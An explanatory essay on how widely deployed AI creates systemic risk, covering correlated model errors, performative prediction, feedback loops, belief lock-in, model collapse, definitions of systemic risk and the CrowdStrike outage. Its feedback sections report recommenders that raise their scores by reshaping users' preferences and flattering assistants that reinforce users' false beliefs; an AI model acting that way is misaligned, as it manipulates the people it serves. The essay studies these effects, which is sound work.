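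Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, however accurate the human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result. Their proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must be better off when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

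The theorem shows that the harm is possible, but not that it is large. In the example, the loss is about 0.25%, and an accurate enough algorithm would beat the human evaluators even if both firms used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much total value a hiring market with shared advice can lose, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves other models of monoculture as an open question. A small loss in total value can also hide a large loss for a few people, such as an applicant whom every firm rejects for the same bad reason.

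### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Having several companies' models would restore some of the cancelling if the models made different mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure whether they do. It divides the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the models failed independently. Suppose three employers' screening models each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors were independent, 0.1% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual share is 1%, the ratio is 10.

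Their experiments give mixed support to the idea that shared components cause shared failures. Models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source, although the two groups had nearly identical accuracy. But image classifiers built from a shared foundation model (a large, general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch.

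Models trained on the same data can all fail a group that is missing from it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a rare group of qualified applicants who happen to be missing from the training data, so that every model built on it may reject them. If the group makes up one in a thousand people, a sample of a thousand has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case five companies sharing that sample may all fail the group. If each company collected its own sample, the chance that all five samples missed the group would be about 0.7%. Today's language models train on far more data than this, so their data probably covers such groups thinly more often than it omits them completely.

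Commercial systems also tend to fail together. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial models that handled text, images or speech between 2020 and 2022. The models all failed or all succeeded on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one model improved, most of the benefit went to people the other models already served correctly.

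*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so models may be becoming less varied as they improve.

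This also weakens a common safeguard, in which developers use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a grader tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The comparison overstates the harm, because 20 good recruiters would also all turn down some applicants who are a poor fit for the job.

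Forecasting gives a more direct estimate of the correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes are now known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula above, three models with this correlation count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters (the paper reports 1.3), so consulting all three adds little to consulting one.

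Part of this correlation comes from the scoring. Spiro measures error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. If three excellent forecasters all put an event at 70% and it doesn't happen, all three have an error of 0.7, though none of them made a mistake. Luck of this kind raises the correlation for any group of forecasters.

Human forecasters aren't independent either. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors, which would limit even a vast crowd to the equivalent of three to ten independent forecasters. If these figures are comparable, replacing the crowd with three language models would lose something, but much less than comparing a million people with one machine would suggest.

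The models' errors also matter more if people adopt them. Spiro tested whether the models influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but once Spiro accounted for both moving towards the truth, the remaining influence was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.36).

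This null result is weak evidence either way. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It used the first forecast after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and GPT-4o did not exist. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, though people with less practice might defer to the models more.

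Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, the human forecasters overestimated the same kinds of event as the models later did. The correlation was 0.87, but it is based on only five categories of question. If the pattern is real, the models may have learned these biases from people. Relying on the models would then reinforce old mistakes more than it would introduce new ones, and models trained on other models' output could carry those mistakes further.

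### Agreement compared with what?

All these measurements compare the agreement between models against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two students each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each is wrong on half the test, so multiplying their error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 25% of the questions. They will both be wrong on 41%, even if they didn't copy from each other or share a teacher.

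*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applied this idea to the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Adding the difficulty of each question to the baseline removed much of the excess agreement on the first leaderboard and made some of it slightly negative.

But the new baseline can also hide real monoculture. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so the researchers infer it from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects will simply look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, their errors seemed independent. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's got wrong.

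They could not tell which explanation was right for the first leaderboard. On the second, which had more varied models, they concluded that some monoculture remained, because the models fell into groups that seemed to reflect who had built them and what they were built from. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so no statistical test can settle the question without a judgement about what agreement to expect.

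The right baseline depends on the purpose. The raw rate of joint failure is the right measure of harm, because a person rejected by every bank is affected the same way whether the models share a flaw or the application was hard to assess. The corrected figure is more useful for deciding whether a wider choice of models would help. Determining whether AI has made things worse requires a comparison with the people who made these decisions before, which most of these studies did not include.

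### One fleet, one correction

Uniformity also lets a company correct every copy at once, as the GPT-4o rollback showed. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles.

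The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). No regulator could take all the human drivers who misread roadworks off freeways, because nobody knows who they are until they make the mistake. Waymo's cars run identical software, so the behaviour of three cars in one construction zone is evidence about how the whole fleet would behave there.

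However, stopping a fleet is easier than repairing it. Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May, and Technopolis News reports that the regulator acted because the incursions continued. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted freeway rides in the state. Halting the rides removed the danger, which is acceptable for taxis that can use other streets, but it would be harder to halt software that a hospital or a bank needs every day.

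Other people can see that a car in a construction zone is in the wrong place. But Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs were more likely than average to give the conversation a thumbs-up.

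## Feedback: when a system changes the people it learns from

The third of the six steps is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the people or data that shape its later outputs. For example, a thumbs-up can be used as training data, so users who have come to enjoy agreement may train the next model to agree even more.

Feedback is often harmless or even intended. A collision warning, for example, is meant to make the driver brake, which prevents the predicted crash. Many loops also fade, because each cycle produces a smaller change than the last. The argument depends on loops that push in a harmful direction and keep going.

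### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper's example is a bank that estimates each loan applicant's risk of default. The bank charges applicants who look risky a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default.

This example uses invented numbers and a formula that Perdomo and colleagues use for a biased coin. Half the applicants look risky and half look safe. At a standard interest rate, 70% of the risky-looking applicants and 30% of the safe-looking ones would default. For each percentage point the bank's estimate is above 50%, the higher interest rate adds 0.2 points to the actual default rate. Estimates below 50% lower the default rate in the same way.

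The bank's first model, trained on old data, estimates that 70% of the risky-looking group will default. The bank raises the group's interest rate, and 74% default. It retrains the model on the new data, the estimate rises to 74%, and 74.8% default. The estimates soon settle at 75%, which matches the group's actual default rate. The model is then *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

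A *performatively optimal* model is the one with the lowest error on the data it produces, and here it is a different model. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where a default counts as 1 and repayment as 0.

| Model | Estimated default rate, risky-looking group | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
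| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overestimates the risk but has the lowest prediction error, which is all that "optimal" means here. Its interest rates push risky-looking applicants closer to certain default and safe-looking ones closer to certain repayment, so their outcomes are easier to predict. A bank that used this model would drive some of its customers into default because doing so lowers the prediction error.

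Ordinary retraining doesn't find the optimal model, because it treats the latest data as given. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that finding that model usually requires exploring how people would respond to every possible model. Checking that a model is stable takes only one more round of retraining.

In the bank example, each retraining closes four fifths of the remaining gap, so the process settles quickly. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if

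ε < γ/β

where ε is how far the data move when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss (how firmly the data pin down one best model), and β is how sharply the slope of the loss can change. In other words, people must not react too strongly to changes in the model. If they do, retraining can go back and forth forever. Suppose a navigation app sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quiet road, which jams. If its developers retrained it on that evening alone, it would avoid the road after the next concert, find it empty, and recommend it again after the one after that.

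Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation based on 18,357 real credit records, in which applicants could adjust three of their ten characteristics, such as how many credit lines they had open. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly but did not settle when they reacted strongly.

A loop that settles can still do harm, though the fact that it settles offers some reassurance to people who expect side effects to correct themselves. At 75%, the bank's estimates match its results exactly, and the bank cannot tell from them that its own interest rates caused five percentage points of the defaults. The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory, so customers would return to their old behaviour as soon as the bank restored its old model. This version of the theory therefore cannot represent an effect that outlasts its cause.

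### Making users easier to predict

A recommender can raise its score in the same way as the optimal bank model. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider one scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by learning its users' tastes better or by changing its users, perhaps by narrowing their interests or driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict.

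Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to change users *present* whenever changing them would raise the score. It is *hidden* if the training method prevents the system from learning to exploit it, for instance by counting only the next click. It is *revealed* if the system would learn to exploit it given enough training and capacity, and *pursued* if the system exploits it.

In one test, a program had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero. The best guess was zero for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then kept the same objective and changed only the method of selection, using population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations,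 the programs often made a worse guess now in return for an easier task later.

They also built a toy news recommender. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and its simulated readers' interests drifted faster and further. The drift was built into the simulation, which raised readers' interest in a topic whenever the recommender put an article about it at the top. The experiment therefore provides evidence about training methods but little about how easily real readers' interests change.

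A company can carry out this kind of selection without meaning to. If it tests several versions of a feed for six months and keeps the one with the most loyal users, it may be choosing the version that changed its users the most.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated how recommender systems affect users' preferences. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which tried to maximise immediate engagement, with one trained to maximise engagement over a series of interactions. They also tried penalising the long-term recommender for moving users away from their initial preferences and from the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

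| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same choices by users' initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but what users chose had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences they started with. The penalty largely solved this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though it would probably matter to a company that depends on advertising.

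Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that steering users toward certain preferences could increase engagement, because users with those preferences made more predictable choices. They also call initial preferences a very crude standard, since people often change their tastes for good reasons.

The short-sighted recommender also shifted users, though less. It had no incentive to, because it gained no reward from their future preferences. The shift was a by-product of what it showed them. Making a system short-sighted removes the reward for steering people, but the system may still steer them by accident, and the only way to find out is to measure how users change. Krueger and colleagues don't think designers should try to prevent every shift, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

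### Counting the same belief twice

An assistant can also learn beliefs from its users and repeat them back. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this can lock a whole population into a false belief. They model one assistant and many users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity.

1. Each user keeps collecting evidence and becomes more confident as it accumulates.
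2. The assistant combines all the users' current beliefs with its own evidence. It gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, which represents how strongly the assistant learns from that user.
3. The assistant tells every user the combined view. Each user adds it to their own evidence with a weight λ₂, which represents how much they trust the assistant.
4. The assistant collects the updated beliefs, which now include its own earlier view, and treats them as new evidence.

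A weight of 1 means trusting the other side's belief as much as one's own, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it. The error is that neither side subtracts what it contributed earlier. It's like telling a friend a rumour, hearing it back from her a week later and taking this as confirmation.

To see when the error grows, follow one unit of the assistant's confidence round the loop. Each of the *N* − 1 users picks up λ₂ units, and the assistant takes back λ₁ times that amount from each of them. One unit therefore returns as (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this is less than 1, the echo fades and everyone's belief converges on the truth. The belief locks in if

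(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so new evidence has less and less effect and the belief stops changing.

With 101 agents (one assistant and 100 users), the condition is 100λ₁λ₂ > 1, so it holds if both weights are above 0.1. Each trip round the loop quadruples confidence if both weights are 0.2, and cuts it by three quarters if both are 0.05.

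The theorem proves only that the belief will almost certainly not settle exactly on the truth. It does not limit how far off the belief will be. If many users start with independent errors, the errors largely cancel, and a belief that locks in near the users' average would be almost right. Lock-in is more dangerous when users start with a shared mistake, because the evidence that would have corrected it arrives too late to have much influence.

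### Simulations and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. The language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions on one of four controversial questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that the people consulted and that took its opinions from theirs. Within 200 rounds, opinions on each question had converged at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

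The instructions probably encouraged this. They described the authority as having expertise, limited each simulated person's opinion to fewer than ten words, and required an unambiguous stance. No new evidence came from outside, and a single model played every part. The simulation shows that the feedback loop can occur in exchanges of text as well as in mathematical models, but real people have other sources of information and can say that a question is complicated.

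Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. The data cover 167,062 users over about a year. They arranged the concepts that users mentioned into a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured diversity by how widely the concepts were spread across it. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

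If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. It fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models, but after they removed conversations that looked automated, it rose again for GPT-3.5-turbo. They suggest that people may have used the two models for different kinds of work, but accept that this wouldn't explain the difference on moral and political subjects. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users, perhaps because they were still discovering what the assistant could do.

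The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches for which there were data. Among the heaviest users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

This pattern fits the hypothesis, but a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. For instance, it might be better at certain tasks and so attract more of them. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. The measure tracks which subjects people raise, not their opinions about them. Two people arguing opposite sides of the same question would count as less diverse than two people who agreed with the assistant about unrelated questions.

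### How much trust the loop needs

Taken literally, the threshold implies that lock-in is almost unavoidable with a billion users, since weights of about 0.00003 would be enough to cause it. But trust tends to fall as groups grow. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

The effect of audience size depends on how fast the assistant's trust in each user falls as the number of users grows. Suppose the assistant has a fixed total weight *c* to divide among its users, so that λ₁ = *c*/(*N* − 1). The condition then becomes *c*λ₂ > 1, which doesn't depend on the number of users. If the assistant averages its users' views (*c* = 1), and they trust it less than their own evidence, lock-in never happens. The number of users is therefore decisive if training adds up their views, but irrelevant if it averages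 them. Real training does some of both, and the weights for a commercial assistant are unknown.

Averaging can still cause a different kind of harm. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI that takes a weighted average of people's beliefs and feeds it back to them while they also talk to one another. People in the model always reach a consensus. The researchers examine whether the AI moves this consensus closer to the average of everyone's original information, which is the best available estimate.

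Even without AI, a large community whose members mostly listen to one another has too much influence on the consensus. An AI that updates quickly learns from beliefs that reflect this imbalance, then reinforces them. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too quickly, essentially no way of weighting people's views improves the consensus across the full range of societies they consider, though some weightings do if it updates slowly enough. Separate systems, each trained on one topic or community, improve learning however quickly they update.

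A fast system doesn't always make things worse, but its designers can't count on it to help unless they know the society well. In the model, people also get no new evidence after the start, so it can't show how quickly facts would correct a distorted consensus. It does suggest that retraining less often on users' current views would be a simple precaution. A company that did this could still withdraw a faulty version within days.

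Qiu and colleagues mention other forces that work against lock-in. People check facts, and models gain some abilities from sources other than human opinion, such as problems whose answers a program can verify. In their model, extra evidence alone would not break a loop above the threshold, because the echo outgrows the evidence. But fact-checking can also lower people's trust in the assistant, which would bring the loop back below the threshold. Real people's confidence also doesn't grow exponentially without limit.

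Studies of real people suggest that trust is often fairly low. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, eight weeks of covert argument barely changed opinions about basic income, and Spiro found no clear sign that Metaculus forecasters had followed the models. Mixing people with AI systems may also help. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems revising stories lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced diversity and creativity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that mixed groups end up less polarised, but other work it cites found that people and AI can amplify each other's small biases.

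Lock-in seems more plausible between one person and a personalised assistant. With two agents, the condition is λ₁λ₂ > 1, and trust is not spread across many people. Two parties who each trust the other less than themselves cannot meet this condition. But a flattering assistant may give the user's opinion far more weight than its own evidence. If it gives that opinion three times the weight (λ₁ = 3), the condition is met when the user trusts the assistant more than a third as much as their own judgement.

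*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls a similar pattern the trust trap. An assistant that matches a user's views earns trust, so the user relies on it more, and the assistant then holds the user to the preferences it learned earlier. This fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people trusted a flattering model more. The pattern would also produce many separate false beliefs, some contradicting each other, rather than one shared by everyone.

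### Models trained on generated text

Generated text can also affect later models directly. Developers train language models largely on web text, and a growing share of that text comes from earlier models. Model collapse is the deterioration of models over successive generations as they train on such output.

When models train on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. A training sample can miss a rare dialect word or a rare group of job applicants, and the model then won't learn about it. If the next model trains only on that model's output, it can't learn about it either. Each generation trained this way can lose more. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this research, reports that Shumailov and colleagues described the resulting defects as irreversible. They are irreversible in the sense that the lost material can't be recovered from the models' own output, but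 developers who kept the original data can train a new model on it.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for data that follow a bell curve, collapse is certain if each generation trains only on the output of the last. It also shows that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) finds that collapse typically appears within a few generations when developers add too little fresh human data.

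Another result covered by *Context Collapse*, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can be harmful, seems to contradict this. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. The 0.1% result concerns models that stop improving as they get more data, which is much milder than becoming useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) also uses a demanding standard, in which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model could count as collapsed by that standard and still be better than its predecessor.

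Results from large training runs are more encouraging. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single round of training on a mixture of natural text and text rephrased by a model did not harm performance. Mixtures containing textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch did noticeably worse on some kinds of text, especially when there was little training data. The kind of synthetic text therefore matters as well as the amount, but results from a single round can't show what would happen over many rounds.

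How close the web is to a closed loop depends on which pages are counted. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. About 10% of all the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The detector makes mistakes, but probably too few to explain these results, since it flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

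The AI-generated share is higher among new articles, but it has stopped growing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's finding that articles written mostly by AI reached 48% of new articles within two years of ChatGPT's launch and have stayed at around half since early 2025.

Some researchers who study AI text online think these levels make collapse a practical problem, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. They recommend labelling generated content at its source, because detecting it afterwards is unreliable. But the web is still far from conditions that would make collapse certain. Most pages show no signs of AI, older text remains available, and developers choose what to train on. The evidence in 2026 suggests that quality and variety will decline gradually if developers are careless, and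 gives little reason to expect sudden failure.

Careful selection of training text can't fully protect a model from changes in the people who write it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that developers can filter out generated material and pay for fresh human writing, but cannot make the behaviour behind that writing independent of AI again. Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel with a sister, accepts its verdict and later describes the quarrel on a forum in their own words has written a human text. No filter would remove it, and the next model would learn the assistant's verdict as a human opinion.

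## Propagation: how a local failure becomes systemic

The third step of the argument also includes the claim that effects spread. Propagation carries an effect to people and organisations that may never have used the system that caused it, such as the sister who gets no apology, whereas feedback returns the effect to that system. People call a failure systemic when it reaches enough people and organisations, but they disagree about whether it has to spread or only has to be large.

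### What counts as systemic

The term "systemic risk" comes mainly from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects definitions from several fields. In 2003, Kaufman and Scott defined systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than individual parts of it, but did not specify how the breakdown happens. Schwarcz's 2008 definition requires a chain in which one event causes successive losses among institutions or markets. A solar storm that disabled every bank at once would be systemic under Kaufman and Scott's definition but arguably not under Schwarcz's.

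After the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance. Under this broad definition, a bank can qualify either because its failure would hurt many customers directly or because it would trigger contagion. A fall in share prices, however large, would not qualify unless it also disrupted a financial service.

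Bloomfield and Wetherilt, whose 2012 definition Hacker and colleagues include, count a serious incident at a single nuclear plant as a systemic event if it damages the plant and could release radioactivity. Dirk Helbing, who studies complex social systems, took almost the opposite view in a 2013 article in *Nature*. He defined systemic risk as the risk of interdependent, cascading failures in a network, with no minimum size.

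The EU's AI Act has a definition of its own, which covers only general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as it stood in May 2026, has three parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
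- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

The Act therefore requires a large impact and the possibility of spread, but the spread need not have happened yet. The value chain runs from a model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to their customers. A flaw passed down this chain reaches many products from one source, without having to spread from one product to another.

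| Definition | Does the harm have to be large? | Does the failure have to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Scott | Yes, an entire system | No |
| Schwarcz | Losses have to accumulate | Yes, along a chain |
| IMF, BIS and FSB | Yes, potentially serious for the real economy | No |
| Bloomfield and Wetherilt | Yes, but one site is enough | No |
| Helbing | No | Yes, through a network |
| EU AI Act | Yes, significant for the EU market | It has to be able to |

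The EU's Code of Practice for these models, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists cascading and difficulty of reversal only as "contributing" characteristics, so a risk can be systemic under the Code even if it doesn't set off a chain reaction and is easy to undo.

Hacker and colleagues object to the first part of the Act's definition. An older model that thousands of businesses rely on could do widespread damage without being among the most advanced. A model can also drop out of the category when better ones appear, even though its risks haven't changed. They argue that this part of the definition contradicts decades of research in finance, where systemic risk comes from how the parts of a system interact. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act has made systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category.

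AI safety researchers often use the term more loosely. Grey and Segerie include slow effects, such as people losing skills because they depend on AI, as well as sudden cascading failures. Kaufman and Scott's definition is probably the most useful for widely deployed AI, because a model with a billion users can fail for all of them without the failure spreading from one user to another.

### Three ways to fail together

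A failure with a common cause affects many organisations at once, without spreading from one to another. Hacker and colleagues point out that if hundreds of companies build on the same language model and it is biased against some group, the bias will appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Cutting the links between the companies would not reduce the bias, but repairing the model would help all of them.

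In contagion, a failure spreads from one system to others connected to it. In May 2017, the WannaCry computer worm used each infected machine to find other vulnerable machines and copy itself onto them. Disconnecting an infected machine kept it from infecting others, so hospitals and companies rushed to unplug theirs.

Shared reactions can also turn a small shock into a large one. In September 2021, a shortage of lorry drivers closed some British petrol stations. It was fairly sensible for each motorist who heard the news to fill up in case their own station was next, but so many did that many more stations ran dry. Bank runs and fire sales of assets work in much the same way, and AI agents that all respond to the same price might too.

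These mechanisms often combine. A common cause can knock out several companies, their suppliers can fail through contagion, and worried customers can then make the shortage worse.

### How far a cascade runs

A simple branching model shows when contagion dies out. Suppose each failure causes *R* others on average. One initial failure then causes *R* more, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

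1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

The average cascade contains 2 failures when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Raising *R* from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 failures, whereas raising it from 0.94 to 0.99 adds about 83.

A network can look stable while this is happening. The table is based on the assumption that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events.

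| *R* | Average total | Cascades that stop at the first failure | Cascades of five failures or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 67% |

When *R*, the average number of further failures each failure causes, rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average cascade grows tenfold. Most cascades are still tiny, and the increase comes from a few enormous ones. The share of tiny cascades falls only from 73% to 67%. An engineer who judged the network by its everyday incidents would need a few hundred of them to detect that change, and might see no enormous cascade in that time. Even when *R* is 1.1, about 82% of cascades die out by themselves. The other 18% would go on forever in the model, but in reality they would continue until nothing was left to break or somebody stopped them.

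*R* also changes in practice. It falls when people intervene or when most of the vulnerable parts have already failed, and it can rise under stress. The IMF, BIS and FSB guidance warns that in a weak economy, problems in fairly unimportant parts of the financial system could trigger a general loss of confidence. An estimate of *R* from a calm year may therefore be too low when the economy is weak.

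For a widely deployed system, the number of initial failures may matter more than *R*, the average number of further failures each one causes. *N* initial failures lead to an expected total of *N*/(1 − *R*). Suppose an assistant's flattery stops a million users from apologising, and each missing apology leads to 0.2 others as friends and relatives stop apologising too. The total is 1.25 million, of which the assistant caused a million directly. Contagion dominates only if *R* is close to 1, and nobody has measured *R* for side effects of this kind.

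### Why helpful links can be dangerous

The same connections between systems can absorb a small shock but spread a large one. Suppose ten AI services each handle 50 units of traffic and can take on 10 more. When a service fails, its customers switch automatically to the others.

If one service fails, the remaining nine take on about 5.6 extra units each, and customers hardly notice. If two fail together, the remaining eight have to take on 12.5 extra units each, which is more than they can handle, so all ten go down. Without automatic switching, eight of the ten would still be running.

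This arrangement would look excellent through years of small failures, since it would prevent an outage every time. The operators could make it safer by having each service refuse traffic beyond its capacity. Some customers would then lose service when two providers failed, but most would keep it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. The update contained detection rules that were separate from the company's AI, so this was not an AI failure. But it is a well-documented case of one change to widely used software causing damage at many organisations at once.

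CrowdStrike's Falcon program works partly inside the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. New versions go through extensive testing, including by Microsoft. CrowdStrike releases detection rules separately so that Falcon can respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields in February 2024, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every early rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules on 19 July required that value, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read past the end of its list.

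The mismatch went undetected because the tests also used a wildcard in the last field, and the tool that checked new rules was designed on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Falcon had no check to stop it reading past the end of the list, and CrowdStrike sent out the new rules without a staged rollout, in which a small group of machines gets an update first.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update went out at 04:09 UTC, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the company withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

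CrowdStrike withdrew the update in just over an hour, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had already crashed. Many crashed again whenever they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The repairs took up to eleven days. By the afternoon of 29 July, the number of Windows machines running Falcon was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference CrowdStrike says is within the normal weekly variation.

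The CrowdStrike failure affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the broad impact to CrowdStrike's customers, who included many businesses that run critical services. The IMF, BIS and FSB guidance suggests judging an institution by its size, how easily others could replace it and its links to the rest of the system. CrowdStrike's share was small, but a hospital could not replace its computers that morning. Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, switched to paper records after 45,000 of its computers crashed, according to Healthcare Brew.

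In the branching model, *R* between the computers was zero, because no crashed machine crashed another. The outage began as millions of separate failures with a common cause. The consequences then spread along ordinary links, for example from an airline's computers to its passengers. The outage was therefore systemic by any definition based on the breadth of the disruption, but a definition that requires a chain of effects would cover only this later spread.

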